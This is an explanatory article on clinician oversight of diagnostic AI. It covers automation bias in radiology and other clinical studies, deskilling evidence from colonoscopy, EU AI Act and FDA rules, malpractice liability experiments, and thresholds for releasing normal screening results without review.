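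Very experienced readers may find false alarms fairly easy to dismiss because they can check the spot the AI marked, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check. In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

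### Why adding AI did not reliably help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Salz and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is called "automation neglect". Clinicians who simply accepted a good AI's predictions would perform at least as well as the AI.

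One habit can produce both this result and that of the mammogram experiment, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of a collapsed lung, the AI puts it at 90%, and she always moves about a third of the way towards the AI. She ends up at 50%. If the lung has collapsed, she has given good advice too little weight, and if it hasn't, she has moved 20 points in the wrong direction. To do better, she would have to know when to trust the AI.

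Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used the same experiment to find out which radiologists benefit from AI assistance. It covered 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 possible findings. Each radiologist read some cases with the AI's predictions and some without, and estimated the probability of every finding. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

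The average improvement was at most about 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, but the effect differed between radiologists. The half who benefited more improved by about 0.5 points, while the other half got worse by about 0.4. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which half a radiologist would be in.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI than stronger ones, although earlier studies had suggested they did. Yu and colleagues show how chance can create that impression. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays without AI will probably do better on the same set the next time, with or without AI, so the improvement can be wrongly attributed to AI. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another, the pattern disappeared.

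The size of the AI's error mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists improved by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, they got worse by 17 points. Such large errors were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the accurate group. Predictions that were too high did more harm than those that were too low by the same amount, and moderately low ones were associated with an improvement. This pattern fits poorly with the eye-tracking study. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from their figures, because the AI's prediction, the reader's own estimate and the reference all vary together.

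The results looked better by AUROC, which measures only how well a reader ranks patients. When the researchers divided radiologists into five groups by unaided AUROC, three groups had clear gains of 0.02 to 0.07. The AI may have helped readers rank patients better without making their stated probabilities more accurate. Ranking may matter more to a clinician deciding whether to sign.

### Two years of sign-off in one hospital system

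In experiments, readers use an unfamiliar AI for a few hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, instead followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lung arteries. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

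The radiologists may have learned that the software was better than they had thought, or they may have started checking less carefully. Agreement rates can't show which happened, but they can be used to work out a minimum number of errors for an assumed rate of false flags. Suppose 20 of every 100 flags were false throughout. Radiologists who rejected 30 must have rejected at least 10 real clots, and radiologists who rejected 12 must have accepted at least 8 false flags. Both groups could have been right only if the software or the patients had changed.

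Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, though mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled over the period. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The share of AI errors a hospital catches therefore depends partly on which radiologists are working.

### Language-model advice and draft reports

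Language models give reasons as well as answers, which might make their mistakes easier to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

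Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which version. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The errors affected only half the cases, so if performance on the rest was unchanged, the loss on the affected ones was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

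Physicians can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through similar cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians with access to it left most of its advantage unused.

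Draft reports are a harder test of sign-off because the draft supplies the wording as well as the diagnosis, and the radiologist has to notice what is wrong or missing. In the pilot study *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists wrote reports by editing either a standard template or a GPT-4 draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. Average reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the drafts. A study with three readers can detect a time saving of that size much more easily than a small rise in serious errors that radiologists miss.

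Radiologists have also used AI drafts in clinical practice. HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025) covers a study led by Jonathan Huang of Northwestern University, in which radiologists documented X-rays more efficiently with drafts and the clinical quality of their reports did not decline. This is better evidence about finished reports than a pilot, but it does not show how often radiologists catch errors. Quality can stay the same either because they correct the drafts' errors or because the drafts contain few. A hospital would need to know which before switching to a weaker model or using a good one on unfamiliar kinds of patients.

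### Google's study of a supervised chatbot

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) studied sign-off as a separate task. Their system, g-AMIE, is a chatbot that interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or advice during the conversation. Afterwards it writes a medical note with a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews the conversation and the note, makes any needed edits, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

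Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Each scenario ran three times, once with the AI system g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to withhold advice and write up the case in the same way. Experienced physicians then oversaw the cases without knowing whether a human or an AI had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

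After oversight, the AI's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It is less clear how much the overseers contributed to the AI's result.

| Who conducted the interview | Scenarios in which editing improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 4 of 60 |
| Early-career physicians | 12 of 60 |
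| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 10 of 60 |

For g-AMIE, editing also made the diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios, more than three times as many as it improved. This matches the last row of the sign-off table, where the AI is good enough that a reviewer has few errors to correct and many correct answers that editing could make worse. The overseers thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed had a clinically significant reason for editing.

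The AI sometimes invented or misremembered details from the interview, about as often as the human clinicians did, but the overseers consistently corrected these errors. They had the transcript beside the note, so they could check a claim against the patient's own words, though they could not check a diagnosis this way.

The overseers' edits may also have seemed to make g-AMIE's notes worse partly because the raters preferred more detail. Overseers often shortened the long notes, for example by cutting the reasons for the diagnoses. The clinicians in the comparison groups had no training in this unusual way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates them. Still, independent physicians approved of the overseer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and when they disapproved, it was usually because they disagreed with the edits. Oversight took about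 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but the overseers found it mentally demanding.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill they need

A clinician can catch an AI's error only if she could have got the case right herself. If she gets less practice because the AI does part of the work, she may catch a smaller share of its errors over the years without anybody noticing.

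Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors at four Polish clinics became worse at finding growths without AI after they began using it. The usual quality measure for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the change with those in the three months after. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) among the 19 doctors, who had each done more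 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two periods differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer growths to find. The later patients were also slightly younger, although more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. But detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which often happens by chance when the starting rates were high partly through luck.

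In the later period of the same study, detection was 25.3% even with the AI switched on, below the 28.4% that the doctors had managed before they had it. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else, such as the mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

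| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with an adjusted figure of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study. The intervals overlap, so the studies don't clearly contradict each other. Two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors.

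The studies also differ in design. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once the AI is removed. That would point to a lapse of attention more than to lost skill, since three months is a short time to forget how to do something one has done for decades. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

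In a reply to letters about the Polish study, the researchers who ran it called their work "hypothesis-generating". In one of those letters, published under the same title as the reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits would at least show whether a particular hospital has a problem, which none of these studies can do.

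### Ways to improve the catch rate

An obvious remedy is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. Someone then reads the image without the AI's influence, and the original opinion stays on file, but clinicians can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. They changed grades about as often because they trusted the AI over themselves as because it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Reading first also uses up the time that AI is meant to save, and it makes little sense for draft reports, since the radiologist would have to write a report before receiving the draft.

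In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence on all three is discouraging. The AI in Yu and colleagues' experiment displayed probabilities, and its large errors still misled radiologists. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and Google's overseers were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

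Seeing the AI's reasoning on a particular case may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing its reasoning. Misleading answers made the physicians less accurate, and seeing the reasoning did not reverse this. The study was too small to measure the effect with any precision.

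A more targeted uncertainty display flags the answers clinicians should doubt. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that combines the model's overall accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Even a fairly good signal can lead clinicians to miss more errors. Suppose a reviewer working without one catches 60% of the 500 errors in 10,000 results, or 300. A signal is then added that marks 1,000 results as doubtful, including 300 of the 500 errors. If she concentrates on the marked results, she might catch 80% of the 300 errors among them but only 10% of the 200 errors elsewhere, for a total of 260.

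Another option is to retrieve similar cases for clinicians to compare with the current one. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested this and other ways of presenting AI output with 69 physicians. When the AI was wrong, the physicians were about as accurate as they were without AI, which suggests that they fell back on their own expertise. This was a survey, so the result needs to be confirmed in routine work, where physicians are busier.

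Clinicians need time to catch AI errors, but time alone is not enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. But the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and the planted errors still misled them. A hospital could set a minimum reading time or cap the number of AI results a clinician signs in an hour. A minimum would not ensure that the clinician examines the image while it is on the screen, but a cap would at least prevent managers from filling all the time saved with extra cases.

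Hospitals can also add test cases with known errors to the normal workload, as researchers do in experiments, provided that staff remove them before they reach a patient's record. So far, planted cases have proved more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it. If a department plants 50 errors and its radiologists catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. The spoil rate is harder to measure because distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 1,000 results known to be correct, and someone has to establish that they are correct.

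Separating roles avoids some of these problems because a person no longer has to check everything the machine does. In the MASAI trial, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Alternatively, the AI and a clinician can work without seeing each other's answers, and a third party can settle disagreements. Automation bias can't affect a clinician who hasn't seen the AI's output, though it may affect the third party. This arrangement saves little labour, and it doesn't catch errors that the AI and the clinician share.

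### Protection or blame

The case for sign-off depends on people and machines making different mistakes. If a radiologist working alone would misread 8% of images, and her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would correctly read 92% of the images the AI gets wrong and could in principle catch 460 of its 500 errors. If she would also misread half of the images the AI gets wrong, she could catch at most 250.

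The true figure is probably between these two. In the 2-factor retrieval study, physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, even when they had not seen its answer. Dermatologists also did worse than usual on the skin photographs that image-recognition networks got wrong. Automation bias then makes clinicians miss some of the errors they could have caught. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that a human and an AI will catch each other's mistakes.

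The opposing view is that sign-off mainly gives a hospital or manufacturer somebody to hold responsible. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, a radiologist who signs 100 a day will see ten such drafts in a working week. If she catches 60% of them, her name will be on the other four, although she may have been as careful as anyone could be at that pace. The arrangement is hardest to defend when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, because when they disagree, she can't easily tell whether the AI has made one of its rare errors or she is wrong.

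Neither view holds for every kind of error. Google's overseers reliably corrected invented details, and very experienced readers dismissed false aneurysms, because they had evidence that could prove the AI wrong. The overseers could check the transcript, and the readers could look at the artery. Sign-off offers much less protection against a tumour the AI has missed, or a borderline diagnosis on which the reviewer has no better information than the AI. Before a hospital relies on sign-off for those errors, it should measure how often its own reviewers catch them, because sign-off alone establishes only who is accountable.

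## What the law asks of the clinician who signs

When a radiologist signs a report, she takes responsibility for the interpretation, whoever or whatever drafted it. US hospitals that treat patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must have the practitioner who interprets an image sign the report. Medicare pays separately for taking an image and for interpreting it, and normally pays for the interpretation only if a physician has produced a written report. An injured patient, a medical board or a court can also use the signature to identify whose work to examine first.

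Signing a report without a real review can lead to legal trouble even if the report is correct. AI Standard of Care's *AI Misdiagnosis Case Tracker* lists a 2024 settlement in which an Atlanta company, The Radiology Group, paid $3.1 million over scans that unlicensed workers in India had interpreted. Radiologists reportedly approved some of the results in as little as 30 seconds. No AI was involved, but a radiologist who approved AI drafts at that speed would be open to the same complaint. The rules that require a signature do not specify how long a review must take or how many errors it should catch.

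### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, describes the review in more detail. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), these include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, as most diagnostic software does.

Under Article 14, the maker has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

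- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Article 26 covers the user, which in medicine is usually the hospital. The text, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The maker therefore has to make a proper review possible, and the hospital has to choose and support the reviewer. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a second opinion on a diagnosis. Article 14 does generally require two qualified people to confirm a match from face recognition, or a similar system that identifies people at a distance, before anyone acts on it.

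Compliance is hard to verify. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the duty concerning automation bias is difficult to enforce and divides responsibility unevenly between makers and users. A maker can show an inspector a warning in the manual, and a hospital can show a training record, but neither proves that a radiologist catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Planting errors would measure how many a radiologist catches, but an inspector who found a catch rate of 40% would have no legal minimum to compare it with.

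Technical standards could fill part of this gap, since the law presumes that a product built to an official EU standard complies with the matching requirement. But the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, listed only one such standard as ready, covering makers' quality management, and the rest as still in development.

### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

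As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are late again.

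Many products will remain exempt after that date. A maker that has already put a type and model on the market can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly. A mammography program that first went on sale in 2027 could still be exempt in 2035. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky calls this a loophole that encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early. The exemption may be less useful for diagnostic AI than for other products, because makers update their models often and a new model could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter to state-run hospitals.

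The duties may also shrink. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and can limit the matching parts of the AI Act, including Article 14. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would go further, moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most requirements do not apply directly. The Digital Omnibus made that move for machinery but not for medical devices.

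Since February 2025, a related duty has required makers and users of AI to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 changes softened this into a duty to support the development of AI literacy, and explicitly do not require any organization to guarantee an individual's level of knowledge.

### The US test for decision-support software

US law uses the clinician's ability to review advice for a different purpose, which is to decide whether software counts as a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria:

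1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

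A program that suggests an antibiotic could meet all four criteria. The doctor can see which symptoms and earlier prescriptions the program used and compare its suggestion with a published guideline. For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient information.

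The January revision widened the exemption somewhat. FDA had previously expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

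FDA also moved urgency to the fourth criterion. It reasons that a professional with little time is unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency worsens automation bias. Software that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours therefore remains a device, while software that estimates longer-term risk may not be one. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

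Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, however carefully a radiologist checks its output. In one of FDA's examples, the agency does not enforce the device rules for a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, which she then revises and finalizes. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, FDA intends to oversee it as a device. A company that sells a tool for drafting reports from X-rays therefore cannot avoid FDA oversight by promising that a radiologist will sign every draft.

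Congress drew this line by the type of data, and FDA notes that it has regulated image software as a device for many years. The line also has a practical basis. A doctor can trace an antibiotic recommendation back to a fever and a guideline, but she cannot follow the steps a neural network takes to calculate a score from a huge number of pixel values. She can check the software's answer by reading the X-ray herself, but this doesn't show her how the software reached it.

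### Following wrong advice, overriding right advice

FDA authorization does not settle who is responsible when a patient is harmed. In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician was less careful than a reasonable colleague and that this caused the harm. If the AI misses a visible tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient's lawyer can argue that a careful radiologist would have seen it anyway. If the AI flags the tumour and the radiologist dismisses the flag, the lawyer can add that she had a warning.

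A clinician is not negligent just because she was wrong. Some of the lung cancers in Huh and colleagues' study were not visible on the X-ray, and no radiologist could reasonably be blamed for missing them. But jurors already know a tumour was there when they judge how visible it was, and if an AI found it, missing it may look careless.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults to act as jurors (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Each read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told the jurors about AI. The table shows the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

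| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for overriding a correct AI than for missing the abnormality without AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave her little protection unless the jurors knew how rarely the AI missed anything. If a system that is nearly always right when it calls a scan clear had also missed the bleed, they could infer that the bleed was hard to see. Jurors were more lenient about overriding a correct AI when they knew that half of its flags were false, because a radiologist who uses such a system has to reject many of them.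 Giving jurors the error rates had a statistically clear effect only for the brain bleed.

The results suggest that radiologists could protect themselves by following every flag, because no one could then accuse them of overriding a correct one. But this would be bad for patients. At a screening clinic, where most flags are false, a radiologist who did this would send many healthy people for further tests. Telling jurors the false-alarm rate would reduce the pressure to follow every flag, if judges allow it as evidence.

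In a second experiment, published in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues varied when the radiologist read the image. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if she had read it only once, after seeing the AI's output, than if she had read it both before and after. She missed the abnormality either way, so the jurors were crediting her for the procedure. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, Bernstein said that reading twice takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the time against the legal risk. According to AJMC, the experiment did not cover cases where the AI also misses the abnormality.

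Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses argue about the image and then reach a verdict together. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose, and the differences between the groups are more useful.

### What courts have decided so far

No widely reported court judgment from 2025 or 2026 decides whether a clinician was negligent in following or overriding a diagnostic AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that most malpractice cases settle privately or take years to resolve.

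A case that did not involve AI shows how settlements keep such questions out of court. Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass* reports that an Oregon jury found a radiologist at fault for missing a mass on a woman's scans two years in a row. Her husband had turned down several settlement offers, which would have required him to accept that the facility was not at fault and to stay silent about the case.

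The closest recent ruling on AI concerns surgery. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Medical AI Reaches the Court* (2026) describes lawsuits over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. Two patients say it gave misleading positions and that they had strokes after injuries to an artery. The companies behind the system deny that its AI caused the injuries. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected a request from the maker, Acclarent, in a dispute over blacked-out parts of its documents. The court did not decide who was at fault, but the ruling matters because a patient who blames the software needs to find out what its maker knew and how it tested the system.

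### Who should answer for a missed error

Critics say that the law calls for a review that clinicians may be unable to perform. Article 14 relies on reviewers' awareness of automation bias, but training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. FDA's reasoning partly supports the critics. If a doctor in a hurry cannot independently review the basis of advice, neither can a radiologist using AI to find brain haemorrhages in an emergency department. FDA responds by regulating the software, which gives some assurance about its average performance. But when the software makes an error on one patient, courts in malpractice cases still look first at the doctor who signed.

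The main argument for holding the signing clinician responsible is that somebody has to answer to the patient. Software cannot explain itself to a family, pay damages or lose a licence. The patient may not know that AI was involved or who made it, and suing a software company can mean a long dispute over documents before anyone considers the injury. Being named also gives the clinician a strong reason to look carefully. In principle, the law requires only that she take reasonable care, so she is not liable for every error she misses.

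This is a good argument for holding a clinician responsible first, but it does not show that she should bear the whole cost. She did not train the model, and an employed radiologist may not have chosen it or decided how many reports to sign in a day. Asharq Al-Awsat argues for dividing the duties. The maker would explain the system's limits and known risks, the hospital would check that the system suits its patients and provide training and monitoring, and the doctor would use it for its intended purpose and report faults. It adds that supervision means little unless the doctor has the time and authority to reject the system's advice.

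US patients can already sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings, and hospitals for careless implementation, training or oversight, according to the legal information site Enjuris. But in most states a medical device maker can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, so disclosing a weakness to radiologists may shift much of the risk to them. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall who worked on the juror experiments, told AJMC that he expects AI companies to get better at shielding themselves from liability.

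The EU is making it easier to sue the maker. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. It may still be difficult to argue that one missed tumour makes a system defective when everyone knew it would miss some.

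When several parties share liability, the patient may still be able to collect the full award from one of them. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the maker, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the radiologist. In some US states, each pays only its own share, so the patient loses half the money if the maker is bankrupt. Other states let the patient collect the full sum from any one defendant, who can then try to recover the others' shares from them. The second rule protects the patient better, but it could leave the radiologist or her insurer paying the maker's larger share.

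## Releasing results without a clinician's review

A few products issue a result that no clinician signs. The FDA authorized IDx-DR to work this way in 2018. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays on its own. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports normal screening mammograms on its own.

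Several precautions replace the radiologist's signature. Vara's certificate covers only routine breast screening of women without symptoms, so it excludes women who come in with a lump. The software releases an exam only if its suspicion score is very low, and it sends every other exam to a radiologist. If results at a site start to look unusual, a monitoring program sends all of that site's exams back to radiologists.

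All three products release a result without a clinician's review only when it is reassuring. IDx-DR refers the people it flags to an eye specialist, and the other two leave anything doubtful to a radiologist. Clinicians therefore see the false alarms but not the missed cases. A screening programme that accepts a threshold also decides in advance that no clinician will review the result of any woman who scores below it.

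### Choosing which cases to release

Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction, because the system answers only some of the cases. Two numbers describe how well it works:

coverage = released cases / all cases

miss rate = released cases with the disease / released cases

Vara's researchers tried the idea on stored images before trying it in clinics. Health Imaging reports that they used 1,193,197 mammography studies and had the system refer an exam to a radiologist whenever its confidence was too low. The combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone.

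A maker needs calibrated scores to predict the miss rate. Scores are calibrated if they match how often cancer occurs, so that among exams given a 0.02% chance of cancer, about 1 in 5,000 has it. The maker can then add up the probabilities for the released exams to estimate how many cancers will be missed. If 10,000 released exams have an average probability of 0.02%, about two should contain cancer. A high AUROC does not guarantee calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new X-ray machine halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would release more exams, including more with cancer.

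Scores do shift in practice. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography system live at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

The table shows what different thresholds would have done in Norway's screening programme. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 women, 688 of whom had a cancer that screening detected. The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10, and the last two rules set a higher threshold for women with dense breasts.

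| Exams released | Share of all exams | Cancers among them | Cancers per 1,000 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 | 0.27 |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 | 0.30 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 in the densest of four groups | 72.1% | 23 | 0.32 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 in the two densest groups | 77.0% | 33 | 0.43 |

The average in the last column rises slowly, which obscures the higher cancer rate among the exams added in the final step. Moving from the third rule to the fourth releases another 4,904 exams with 10 more cancers among them, or about 2 per 1,000. A programme deciding whether to loosen its threshold should look at the rate among the exams it would add. The table counts only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so it omits any that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

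Developers often choose a threshold based on how much work they want to remove. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, one research group chose its threshold in advance so that about half of all exams would need no reader. Vara used past German exams to set a threshold that would tag about 60% as normal. Developers could instead fix the highest acceptable miss rate first and release as many exams as it allows, but someone would then have to defend that rate in public.

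Newer systems also estimate how reliable each of their readings is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that one such system for mammograms had a negative predictive value of 94.6%. In ordinary screening, clearing every woman without reading her mammogram would give a value of about 99.3%, because so few have cancer. The test set must have contained far more cancers than a clinic sees, so the figure doesn't show how many a programme would miss if it released cleared exams without review.

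### How many exams it takes to show that misses are rare

Suppose a programme will accept autonomous release only if fewer than 0.5 cancers per 1,000 released exams go undetected. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n exams is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives statisticians their "rule of three":

upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n, if n cases contain no miss

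A limit of 0.5 per 1,000 is 0.0005, so the programme needs 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 released exams with no missed cancers. It also has to follow those women, usually until their next screen, because a cancer that nobody saw on the mammogram will show up only later.

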